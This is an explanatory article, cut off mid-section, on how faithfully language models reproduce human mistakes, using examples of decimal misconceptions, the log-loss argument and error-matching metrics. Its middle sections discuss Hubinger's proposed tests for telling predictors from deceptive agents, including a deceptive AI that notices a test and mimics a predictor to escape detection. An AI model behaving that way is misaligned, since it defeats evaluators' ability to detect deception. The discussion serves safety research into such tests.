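# How faithfully language models simulate people who make mistakes

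## What does it mean for a language model to simulate someone who makes mistakes?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can write as someone else, such as a weak chess player, a pupil who struggles with fractions, or a volunteer in a psychology experiment. The simulated agent is the person or character a user prompts the model to imitate. A simulation is faithful when the model's answers, including the wrong ones, follow the same distribution as the agent's. People are often wrong, so a model that answers every question correctly does not simulate most of them faithfully. Researchers in education, psychology and AI safety have begun to measure how faithful these simulations are.

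Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer as a ten-year-old who believes that longer decimals are always larger, and then asks whether 0.35 or 0.8 is larger. "0.35, because it's got more numbers in it" is a faithful answer. "0.8, because eight tenths is more than three tenths and a bit" is correct, but this child would not give it. "0.35, because 3 is more than 8" is wrong for a reason unrelated to the child's belief, and a model that made errors at random could produce it. A marker who looked only at the number chosen would score this answer the same as the faithful one.

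Real children do compare decimals this way, and for different reasons. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes whole number thinkers, who read the digits after the point as a whole number and so think 0.35 is larger than 0.8. Column overflow thinkers squeeze several digits into one column, reading 0.35 as 35 tenths but 0.043 as 43 hundredths. Reverse thinkers believe the columns after the point are tens, hundreds and thousands. Other children tend to pick the shorter decimal as larger, including reciprocal thinkers, who treat 0.35 as something like 1/35. These descriptions imply the following choices of the larger number.

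| Way of thinking | 0.35 or 0.8 | 0.043 or 0.5 | 0.35 or 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Whole number | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.41 |
| Column overflow | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Reverse | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.35 |
| Reciprocal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

On the first pair, three different misconceptions produce the answer 0.35, and the reciprocal thinker gets the right answer for a wrong reason. It takes all three pairs to tell the five children apart. The prompt in the example also doesn't specify how a child who goes by length alone would choose between 0.35 and 0.41, which are the same length.

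### From next-token prediction to a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) w₁ … wₙ, the model assigns a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) to every token that might come next. Developers train it on a very large body of human text, adjusting the network to reduce its prediction error. To generate text, software samples, or draws, one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

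Faithfulness is a property of the model's whole distribution of answers, so a researcher can learn little about it from a single reply. For example, after the ten-year-old prompt, the model might put 70% of its probability on "0.35" and 30% on "0.8" (treating each number as a single token for simplicity). A researcher who samples a hundred replies will then get 0.35 about seventy times. If the software always picks the most likely token instead, all hundred simulated children will say 0.35.

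The prompt is the text a model starts predicting from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as conditioning in the statistical sense, meaning the model predicts what text probably comes next given that the prompt exists. Predicting well depends on inferring the circumstances that produced the prompt. In the paper's example, a prompt describes a man leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him infers that he is going home to his family, while a model with more information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, might infer an earthquake.

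A persona prompt is text that tells a model whom to simulate. For a purely predictive model, it serves as evidence about where the words came from. A sentence about a ten-year-old who believes longer decimals are larger could come from a handbook for teachers, where the child's wrong answer would normally follow, or from a worksheet that is about to correct the child. The user can supply only text, and the model's prediction depends on which source that text makes likely.

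*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. Because those characteristics are stable, inferring them makes the speaker's next words easier to predict. The paper reports the hypothesis that training on text therefore teaches models to simulate the people who wrote it.

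A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a developer can turn one into a chatbot with very little work by writing a short preamble that describes a helpful assistant, adding some sample dialogue, and letting the model continue the script each time the user types something. Companies go further and train the base model to be an assistant, a stage called post-training. This includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely.

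*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters before post-training, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a user who asks a chatbot to be a ten-year-old is asking the Assistant, which developers have shaped to be knowledgeable and accurate, to play another character. In the forum copy of the post, the researchers add that they are unsure how complete this account of assistants is.

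### Slips, systematic errors and whole classrooms

A slip is a random error that the agent would not reliably repeat. A child who understands decimals may circle the wrong number because she misread the question, then circle the right one a minute later. A systematic error comes from a misconception, which is a stable false belief or a faulty method, so anyone who has identified the misconception can predict the error. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who works out 182 − 125 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and gets 63 instead of 57. On 64 − 28, the same method gives 44 instead of 36.

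Do and colleagues also infer how a pupil with a misconception should respond to a teacher after giving a wrong answer. The pupil should correct the misconception if the teacher addresses the faulty idea, but hold on to it or ask why if the teacher says only that the answer is wrong.

Telling the two kinds of error apart is hard even in a classroom. A flawed rule gives right answers to many questions (whole number thinking gets every pair of equal-length decimals right), so pupils and teachers can blame the remaining errors on carelessness, according to the University of Melbourne summary. Misconceptions can also change over time. The University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* presents results that Kaye Stacey and Vicki Steinle collected from 3,204 pupils at 12 schools in Victoria, Australia, using a test of 30 decimal comparisons given about every six months.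 A pupil whose answers showed longer-is-larger thinking had a 0.44 chance of showing it again on the next test. One girl, whom the page calls Sally, moved back and forth for three years between whole number thinking and a pattern that fits column overflow.

The same data show why simulating an individual's errors differs from simulating a population's. In Year 5, when most Victorian pupils are ten or eleven, 46% showed longer-is-larger thinking, 14% showed shorter-is-larger thinking and 24% answered expertly. The other 16% followed no consistent known rule. If every classified pupil answered according to their classification, 46% of the year group would pick 0.35 over 0.8, 38% would pick 0.8, and the rest could pick either. So a faithful model asked only for "a Year 5 pupil" should choose 0.35 in between 46% and 62% of samples. If the prompt specifies the longer-is-larger belief, the model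 should choose 0.35 nearly every time.

Matching the population's rate on each question is still not enough. If a model compares ten pairs like 0.35 and 0.8, and independently picks the longer decimal with probability 0.54 each time, the average score would look about right for Year 5. But the chance that a simulated pupil gets all ten wrong would be 0.54¹⁰, or about 0.2%, whereas about 46% of the real year group would do so if they stuck to their rule. Real classes contain some children who are consistently wrong and others who are consistently right, and this simulated class would contain almost none of either.

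### Skill, mistakes and limits on knowledge

A faithful simulation has to meet three demands, and a model can meet one while failing another.

A faithful simulation must match the person's level of skill. For a pupil, this is the share of questions answered correctly; for a chess player, it is playing strength. Skill is the easiest requirement to check, but also the easiest to fake, because a programmer could replace some of a perfect model's answers with random wrong ones until its score fell to the target.

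A faithful simulation must also give the same wrong answers as the agent it simulates, on the same questions. *StudentSim* (2026), which reviews work on simulated students, cites findings that they differ systematically from real students in both solve rate and error type. A simulation can match one without matching the other. For example, a simulated pupil might make a real pupil's error of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, but make it on one problem in ten, while the real pupil makes it on every problem that requires borrowing.

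Finally, the simulation needs the right limits on knowledge. The simulated ten-year-old may pick 0.35 as required and then, two questions later, remark that 0.35 is thirty-five hundredths and 0.8 is eighty. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) calls this competence leakage and distinguishes two forms of it in the simulated pupils that trainee and working teachers practise on. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses facts or procedures that the assigned profile rules out. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices its own misconception, or learns from the conversation when the profile requires it not to. Simulators can also show what the paper calls under-competence, where the pupil fails at something it should be able to do under the profile.

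Sounding like a child is separate from all of these. A model can misspell words and complain about homework while comparing every decimal correctly. *StudentSim* also cites teachers who criticized the manner of simulated students, finding them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the field should put fidelity to what the learner knows ahead of surface realism. It builds a framework on this proposal but does not test it experimentally.

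### Who needs faithful mistakes

Tutoring research has the most immediate use for simulated people who make mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists work that uses models to predict students' errors and to estimate how hard exam questions are. If the simulated students get nearly everything right, every question looks easy. Developers also test AI tutors on simulated pupils, but if the pupils drop their misconceptions at the first hint, the test can't show whether the tutor can diagnose them.

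Behavioural scientists would like to test experiments on simulated subjects before paying for human ones, and many of their classic experiments study the mistakes people make. A pilot run will mislead them if the simulated subjects give correct answers far more often than real people do, a problem called hyper-accuracy distortion.

Companies that build AI products can also use simulated users to find out where people will go wrong. The nearest published work often concerns choices that have no correct answer. For instance, *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) presents Narriva, a system that writes a text persona for one person and then prompts a model to answer unseen privacy questions on that person's behalf. Narriva can generate several personas for the same person and keep the one that best predicts their answers to a small set of calibration questions. The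 same check would work for mistakes, because it measures agreement with the person, whether or not the person chose well.

AI safety researchers' interest in the question starts from a view of what language models are. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) argued that a model trained on prediction is best understood as a simulator, and the characters in its output as simulacra, which it runs much as the laws of physics run physical objects. On this view, the model is not trying to make any character succeed. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells an anecdote from the essay in which a user got a poor answer to a question, asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and got a good one. The first prompt had led the model to predict a different text. *Simulators* holds that a predictive model can simulate agents of any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's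 power", so a strong model should be able to portray a weak chess player.

Shanahan and colleagues add that such a model does not settle on one character in advance. They compare it to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. A prompt for "a child who finds decimals hard" fits all four misconceptions in the table. Once the model has picked 0.35 as the larger number, that answer rules out the reciprocal thinker but leaves the other three possible.

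Hubinger and colleagues base a safety proposal on a related idea. They suppose that a developer has a powerful model that is a predictive model of the world, and ask what useful work people could get from it, up to and slightly beyond human level, by conditioning it carefully. Their main worry is that the model might predict the output of a dangerous AI, and their main remedy is to condition it towards predicting humans. They acknowledge that a language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent, and they are uncertain whether the predictive view still holds after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mistakes matter to this proposal because a prediction of what a human would write has to include the human's errors. Some argue that a model that cannot portray errors is pursuing correct answers instead of predicting.

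More recent work aims to build AI that makes predictions without being trained to imitate people. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical framework, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. The announcement lists training systems to imitate people and training them to optimise for outcomes among the ways an AI could quietly become goal-directed.

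## Why should a good predictor reproduce mistakes, and what would it mean if it did not?

Developers train a language model to predict each token of real text. They score each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if the next token in a training text is a child's wrong answer, a model that predicted the wrong answer gets a lower loss than one that predicted the right answer.

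Suppose a certain prompt occurs many times in the training text, and continuation x follows it with frequency p(x). A model that gives each x the probability q(x) then pays, on average:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the continuations, measures how unpredictable they are, and no model can reduce it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between p and q. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by giving every continuation, including wrong answers, its true probability.

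A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 63 to 182 − 125, where the correct answer is 57. Suppose that, wherever pupils attempt this problem in the training text, 60% write 57, 30% write 63, and 1% write each of ten other wrong numbers. Three models would have the following losses on these answers.

| Model | Probability of 57 | Probability of 63 | Probability of each other number | Average loss |
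|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pupils | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.13 |
| Right score, errors at random | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1.63 |
| Almost always correct | 0.99 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 2.81 |

The model with the best arithmetic has the highest prediction loss. The model in the middle row matches the pupils' average score exactly, but its loss is still higher than the first model's because it has not learned which mistake the pupils make.

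This argument is about how often mistakes appear in text. Pupils make many errors that nobody types up, and editors remove many others before publication, so even a perfect predictor of the web could underestimate how often children get a sum wrong. Real models also don't reach the minimum loss, and the formula doesn't determine which errors a model of limited size will learn first.

### Working out who is writing

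Like a persona prompt, earlier answers in a document are clues to who wrote it, and a good predictor should use them. Suppose careful authors, who get 95% of questions right, wrote 80% of a pile of unsigned answer sheets, and weak authors, who get 30% right, wrote the other 20%. Before seeing any answers on a sheet, a predictor should expect the first one to be right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

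Now the first answer is wrong. Weak authors answer wrongly 70% of the time and careful authors 5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the author is weak by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. Those odds start at 1 to 4 and reach 686 to 1 after three wrong answers. The last column of the table shows a model that tries to answer correctly and can get 98% of the questions right.

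| Wrong answers so far | Probability that the author is weak | Predictor's accuracy on the next question | Accuracy of a model pursuing correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 | 78% | 44% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 31% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 30% | 98% |

The model in the last column doesn't use the evidence about the author, so its accuracy doesn't change. The predictor's accuracy drops, and the drop doesn't depend much on the 80/20 split. If only 1% of the authors were weak, three wrong answers would still bring its accuracy down to about 32%.

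Unlike the weak authors in the example, pupils with a misconception do not miss questions at random. After seeing three answers that fit the smaller-from-larger rule, a predictor should expect 44 for 64 − 28. But it should expect the correct answer, 43, for 75 − 32, because no column needs borrowing and the faulty method works. A predictor that has identified the pupil's misconception becomes less accurate only on questions the pupil would get wrong.

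Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a small network for this kind of inference. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and the three types are equally common. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained the network on them without author labels.

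When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The authors in this experiment hold conflicting beliefs but don't differ in skill, and their world is tiny. Still, the network learned to infer an unlabelled author's type and continue the text to match.

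Andreas also gives an example from a version of GPT-3, a much larger model, in which a character named Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is described as a physicist, Pat predicts that both will fall at the same rate. When Pat is described as someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the model then adds that this is incorrect and explains why. So the model could give the naive answer even though it could also produce the right one.

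### Predicting an error without being prone to it

A more capable model should be better at reproducing people's wrong answers, though this can seem odd. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post about whether models trained on human text must stop at human ability. He argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

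He applies the same reasoning to mistakes. A person needs no special insight to make an error, but an observer needs detailed knowledge of that person to foresee which error they will make. If the observer is also an actress and plays the person on stage, she will make the errors she foresaw without becoming more error-prone herself. On this argument, a predictor that knows 182 − 125 is 57 can still write 63 when simulating someone who would make that mistake.

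Yudkowsky concludes that a system trained on such a task would probably not think the way humans do. A commenter on his post disputes this, arguing that what a loss function rewards tells us little about what a system will end up doing. People have every incentive to predict lottery numbers, for example, but they can't. Both humans and language models have limited resources, and they use them where doing so improves prediction the most. The commenter also distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to emulate the process that produced it. For 182 − 125, a model can apply the pupil's rule to each column and write 63 without computing the correct answer, 57.

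The two sides disagree about what happens inside the model, but under either view the systematic error should appear in its output. If the reply is right, a model that portrays a pupil's misconception may be using the pupil's faulty method, and knowing the correct method would not help it portray the misconception.

Unlike systematic errors, random errors can't be predicted one by one. The commenter compares a mind that could foresee a person's random errors to one that could foresee lottery numbers. A predictor can at best learn how often slips happen and what they tend to look like. If a real pupil and a simulated pupil both slip at random on 5% of 200 questions, each will slip about ten times, but they will slip on the same question only 0.5 times on average. A faithful simulation can therefore make the same systematic errors as the person on the same questions, but it can match only the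 rate and typical forms of the slips.

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts that the training task is prediction, but says the post barely addresses its headline claim that the models themselves are predictors. Training selects for low loss, which a system could reach through a collection of heuristics or because good prediction serves some other aim. The reviewer adds that developers now also train models on synthetic data and human feedback, so by 2024 the question of a model trained only to predict human text had become academic. The log-loss argument therefore gives firm reason to expect base models to reproduce mistakes, but it applies to assistants only as far as post-training leaves the model's predictions in place.

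### Tests that should separate predictors from agents

A model's behaviour might show what kind of system it is, even if its training does not. In 2023, alongside the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, Evan Hubinger suggested several ways in which a predictor should behave differently from an agent, meaning a model with aims of its own. He was mainly concerned with two AI systems that look alike from outside. One deceives its developers to pursue a long-term goal. The other has no such goal, but predicts what a deceptive AI would do and outputs that.

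Hubinger proposes giving a predictor and a real deceiver reliable information about the population of deceptive AIs. If most of them end up with goal X, the predictor should start to portray an AI with goal X, while the real deceiver already has a goal and little reason to change it. This test is easier to run on mistakes, since researchers can't directly measure a deceptive model's goals. They could tell a model that 90% of the pupils in a class picked 0.35 as larger than 0.8, then ask it to answer as one of them. A predictor should move towards 0.35, while a model that pursues correct answers should stay with 0.8.

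Neither a predictor nor an agent will react to the information unless it accepts it as true. An agent that does accept it may also change its behavior somewhat. Hubinger's example is a model trying to be helpful, for which news of what most helpful AIs do is evidence of what is helpful. Similarly, for a model that pursues correct answers, the majority view on a hard question is some evidence about the truth. Hubinger therefore thinks the test mainly shows which of several models are more predictor-like, and cannot establish that any one model is a predictor.

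He also points out that a predictor covers a whole distribution of agents, whereas a real agent is a single draw from it. Suppose researchers stage a situation in which a deceptive AI could safely reveal itself, and 99% of deceptive AIs would see through the trick. A real deceiver would then have a 99% chance of going undetected, and repeating the test on it would not help. A predictor of deceptive AIs should reveal itself in about 1% of samples, so 300 samples would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Researchers could test for mistakes in a similar way by asking a model for many answers from "a Year 5 pupil". A predictor's answers should vary as the year group's do, including the unusual ones, while a model pursuing correct answers will keep giving the same one.

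Hubinger credits Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez with the most direct test, which is to fill a prompt with examples of the model itself acting poorly and see what it does next. An agent should still act well, because its past record doesn't change its goals, while a predictor should infer that the examples probably come from a bad agent and continue to act poorly.

### What happens when models see their own wrong answers

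In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) have since run experiments close to this test on ten models, although they designed them to study reliability. In one set-up they placed wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns and posed the problem again without giving feedback. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. With mistakes in the context, strong models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse on maths problems and 40% worse on coding problems. Performance dropped by a further 14% or more as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

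A predictor's performance should also fall as mistakes accumulate in the context, but these results have a simpler explanation. The wrong answers were to the same problem the model then had to solve, so it could fail just by copying them, and Nam and colleagues did find models repeating answers from the context. A wrong suggestion from the user also isn't evidence that the assistant is weak. Pfau and Perez's test needs new questions, so that a model has no answers to copy and can only carry over a level of skill.

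*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a closer test, in which researchers edited the chat history of a long task so that a chosen share of the earlier turns contained errors. At turn 100, models were much more accurate after a fully correct history, and their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The histories were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. Alibaba's Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect when they ran with thinking enabled, writing out reasoning before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

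In terms of the answer sheets, the models without thinking behaved somewhat like predictors, and the thinking models behaved like the one in the last column of the table. But written reasoning also lets any model work out an answer afresh, so the result may reflect the extra working more than any difference in the models' goals.

Training can also counter the effect. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, and added conversations with synthetic errors to the training data. Under bad contexts, the resulting models did 43–60% better than models trained the same way without the errors. Most users would want an assistant that recovers from its own mistakes, so developers have good reason to train for this. A model trained this way will look like an agent on Pfau and Perez's test, however it behaves elsewhere.

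A model can also follow bad answers with more bad answers without inferring anything about the author. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains an argument from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, using chess analysis as the example. A model may write that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing a text unlike any it learned from. It treats the false statement as true, and its later moves drift into nonsense. Another commenter replies that models apparently do correct mistakes in their written reasoning, which is evidence that this drift isn't inevitable.

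The kinds of errors a model makes can help distinguish drift from prediction, which a drop in accuracy alone can't do. A model that has inferred that a chess player is weak should go on to play legal, plausible, weak moves, while one that has drifted will play moves that no human of any strength would choose.

### What a missing mistake shows

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer as a child who thinks longer decimals are larger, and the model answers 0.8 every time. A model that pursues correct answers would do this, and it is tempting to conclude that the model is one. How far the evidence supports that conclusion depends on how often a predictor would do the same:

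odds after the test = odds before × P(no error | pursues correctness) / P(no error | predictor)

Suppose a model pursuing correct answers would leave out the error 95% of the time. A predictor might also leave it out, perhaps because the prompt resembles a worksheet that is about to correct the child, because the misconception is rare in its training text, or because the software always picks the most likely token. If these possibilities give a predictor a 60% chance of leaving out the error, the omission is only about 1.6 times as likely from a model pursuing correct answers as from a predictor. A researcher who started out 50% confident that the model was pursuing correct answers should then move to 61%. If the researcher rules out most of these possibilities, so that a predictor would leave out the error only 5% of the time, the ratio becomes 19 and the researcher's confidence should rise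 to 95%, even though the model's answers are the same.

The number of samples matters too. If real pupils make an error 30% of the time, a faithful simulation has about a 3% chance of giving ten correct answers in a row, so that result would be surprising. If they make it 5% of the time, the chance is about 60%, and the same result is almost no evidence about whether the simulation is faithful.

Even if the ratio is high, we can't be sure what the model is predicting. A pure predictor might have learned that assistants play children badly and give right answers where a child would make mistakes. Its output would then lack the child's errors because it was accurately predicting how an assistant would play the child.

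Reproducing a child's mistakes is also weak evidence that a model is a predictor. A goal-directed model that aims to satisfy the user would try to play the child well, mistakes included, because the user asked for a child. This would take the skill of Yudkowsky's actress but no intent to deceive. If a predictor would produce the right errors with probability 0.8 and the goal-directed model with probability 0.7, seeing them barely changes the odds between the two. The errors are, however, evidence against a model that gives correct answers whatever its instructions.

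With a persona prompt, both a predictor and an agent that does what it is asked have a reason to make mistakes, so the result is more informative if the mistakes are missing. With a prompt full of the model's own poor answers and no instruction to continue in the same way, only the predictor has a reason to answer badly. In that case, the result is more informative if the mistakes continue, provided the researcher has ruled out copying and drift.

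A deceptive agent is harder to detect because it could notice the test and behave as a predictor would. Hubinger and colleagues give this warning about their own list of behavioural signs of agency. They say such tests cannot verify that a model is not deceptive, though they may help to spot precursors of deception. They also want researchers to test models that were not trained on the questions, because they expect that direct training could produce whatever answer the developer wanted.

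A predictor conditioned to behave like an agent should look more like one, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing models with people on the same questions. A model that behaves much more like an agent than people do is probably not just predicting a person, though it might be predicting someone unusually agentic. Researchers can apply the same comparison to mistakes if they have data on how often real people make each one.

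## How is the match between simulated and human errors measured?

The simplest check on a class of simulated pupils is to compare its average mark with a real class's. If real pupils get question i right with frequency hᵢ, and simulated pupils with frequency sᵢ, then over n questions:

accuracy gap = |(1/n) Σ sᵢ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ|

Two classes can earn the same average mark even if one finds fractions hard and percentages easy while the other finds the reverse. To catch this, researchers correlate the difficulty of the questions for the two classes, usually with Pearson's r, where s̄ and h̄ are the averages of the two lists:

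r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (hᵢ − h̄)²]

An r of 1 means the simulated success rates rise in a straight line with the real ones, and an r of 0 means there is no linear relationship. But r does not measure differences in overall level. If simulated pupils score 20 percentage points higher than real pupils on every question, r is still 1, so readers of a study that reports only r can miss that the simulated pupils are far too good.

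Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used this measure on 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a US national test that publishes pupils' results for each question. They prompted ten open models to play pupils at four skill levels, in classes of up to 300. The combined answers of the three best models correlated with real success rates at 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. When they instead asked a model what percentage of pupils would get a question right, the correlation was close to zero.

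The same simulated pupils were much worse at choosing the wrong answers that real pupils choose. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31–47% of questions, depending on the model. For a question with four options, picking at random among the three wrong ones would produce a match a third of the time, not the 25% the paper gives as chance. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports a similarly weak link, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.37 between the probability a model gives each wrong option and the share of pupils who choose it.

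### One question, two simulators

To check wrong answers, researchers compare the full distribution of answers to a question. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the human distribution P and the simulated distribution Q, and halves the sum so that the result runs from 0 to 1:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the log-loss argument, compares the two by their ratio:

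D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A, and 40% of people choose it, while 45% choose B, 10% choose C and 5% choose D. Simulator X also chooses A 40% of the time, but it chooses B 5% of the time and D 45% of the time. Simulator Y chooses A 90% of the time. Simulator Z picks an option at random.

| | A (correct) | B | C | D | Accuracy gap | Total variation | Divergence from people (nats) |
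|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | | | |
| X | 40% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 0 points | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Y | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 50 points | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15 points | 0.35 | 0.28 |

X is closer to the human answers by total variation, and Y is closer by the divergence. Total variation is the amount of probability on the wrong options, regardless of which options it should have gone to. X has 40 points too many on D and Y has 50 too many on A, so Y is further from the human answers by this measure. The divergence grows when the simulator rarely gives an answer that people often give. X gives B, the most common human answer, at only a ninth of its real frequency. Y gives B at about a sixth of its real frequency and also gives C and D too rarely, but its total divergence is slightly smaller.

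The divergence can be split into a part for how often the simulator is wrong and a part for which wrong answers it gives:

D(P‖Q) = D(right or wrong) + (share of people who are wrong) × D(wrong answers only)

For X, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.88. For Y, the first part is 0.75 and the second is only 0.004. Of the people who get the question wrong, 75% choose B, 17% choose C and 8% choose D, while Y's wrong answers split 70%, 20% and 10% across the same options. So Y makes far too few mistakes but chooses among the wrong answers much as people do, whereas X makes the right number of mistakes but distributes them differently. A researcher who wants wrong answers to test a tutor on could use Y and discard its correct answers. X is the better choice for a researcher who wants to know how many pupils will pass. The two parts are worth reporting separately because a single total hides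 this difference.

One weakness of the divergence is that it becomes infinite if the simulator gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, this measure ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, Y also scores better on it, with 0.21 against 0.27 for X.

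The random simulator is closer to people than either X or Y on all of these distances, which is easy to miss when a study reports distances without a baseline. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the baseline into their score, where U is the uniform distribution:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A perfect match scores 100 and random guessing scores 0. On the example question, X would score −14 and Y would score −43. SimBench itself divides by the average distance across a whole dataset, for stability. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic games and factual questions. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

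### Matching a population or matching a person

The distances above compare groups. Negative log-likelihood applies the log loss from training to people's answers, one person at a time, so it can also reward a simulator for telling people apart:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log qₙ(xₙ)

Here xₙ is person n's answer and qₙ is the simulator's distribution for that person. If the simulator uses the same distribution for everyone, the negative log-likelihood is again the entropy of the human answers plus the divergence. In the example, X scores 1.98, Y scores 1.86 and a perfect match to the population scores 1.11. A simulator can score below 1.11 only by using information about the individual, such as whether the pupil made the same mistake on the previous question. Researchers also use negative log-likelihood to score models on Psych-201, a collection of data from psychology experiments.

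A simulator can match a population well and still predict its members poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographic details of survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the real ones. The surveys ask for opinions, which have no correct answer, but the same measures apply to errors. When asked to state a probability for each answer on a US survey, the models closely reproduced the overall distribution, with Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023. The paper also compared the models' guesses about individuals with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. No model beat the table on the US survey, and on a survey of values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

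Accuracy at predicting individuals' answers also conflicts with faithfulness. In the four-option example, a simulator that samples from exactly the human distribution would match a randomly chosen person's answer 37.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.45² + 0.10² + 0.05²). A simulator that always answers B would match 45% of the time, although it would never get the question right and would show no variety. Scoring by negative log-likelihood would rule out the second simulator, which gives zero probability to the answers that 55% of people chose.

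Another stricter test compares the correlations between people's answers to different questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does this for survey questions, using one table of correlations for real people and another for simulated people. This test would catch the earlier example of a simulated Year 5 class with the right average score but hardly any pupils who are consistently wrong.

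### Missing the same questions

To check whether a simulator makes mistakes on the same questions as a particular person, researchers can compare their answers one question at a time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced this measure to compare people with image-recognition networks, and called it error consistency. They count the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, c_obs. They then subtract the agreement that two unrelated answerers with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would reach by chance:

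c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa (κ) is a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, corrected for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. The correction matters most when both answerers are accurate. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) gives the example of two answerers who are each 95% accurate. They will agree on at least 90% of items even if they never make the same mistake. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so at 90% agreement κ would be slightly below zero.

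Suppose a pupil and a simulator each get 60 out of 100 questions right. By chance they would both miss 16 questions and both get 36 right, so c_exp is 0.52. If they instead miss 32 of the same questions, they agree on 84 questions and κ is 0.67.

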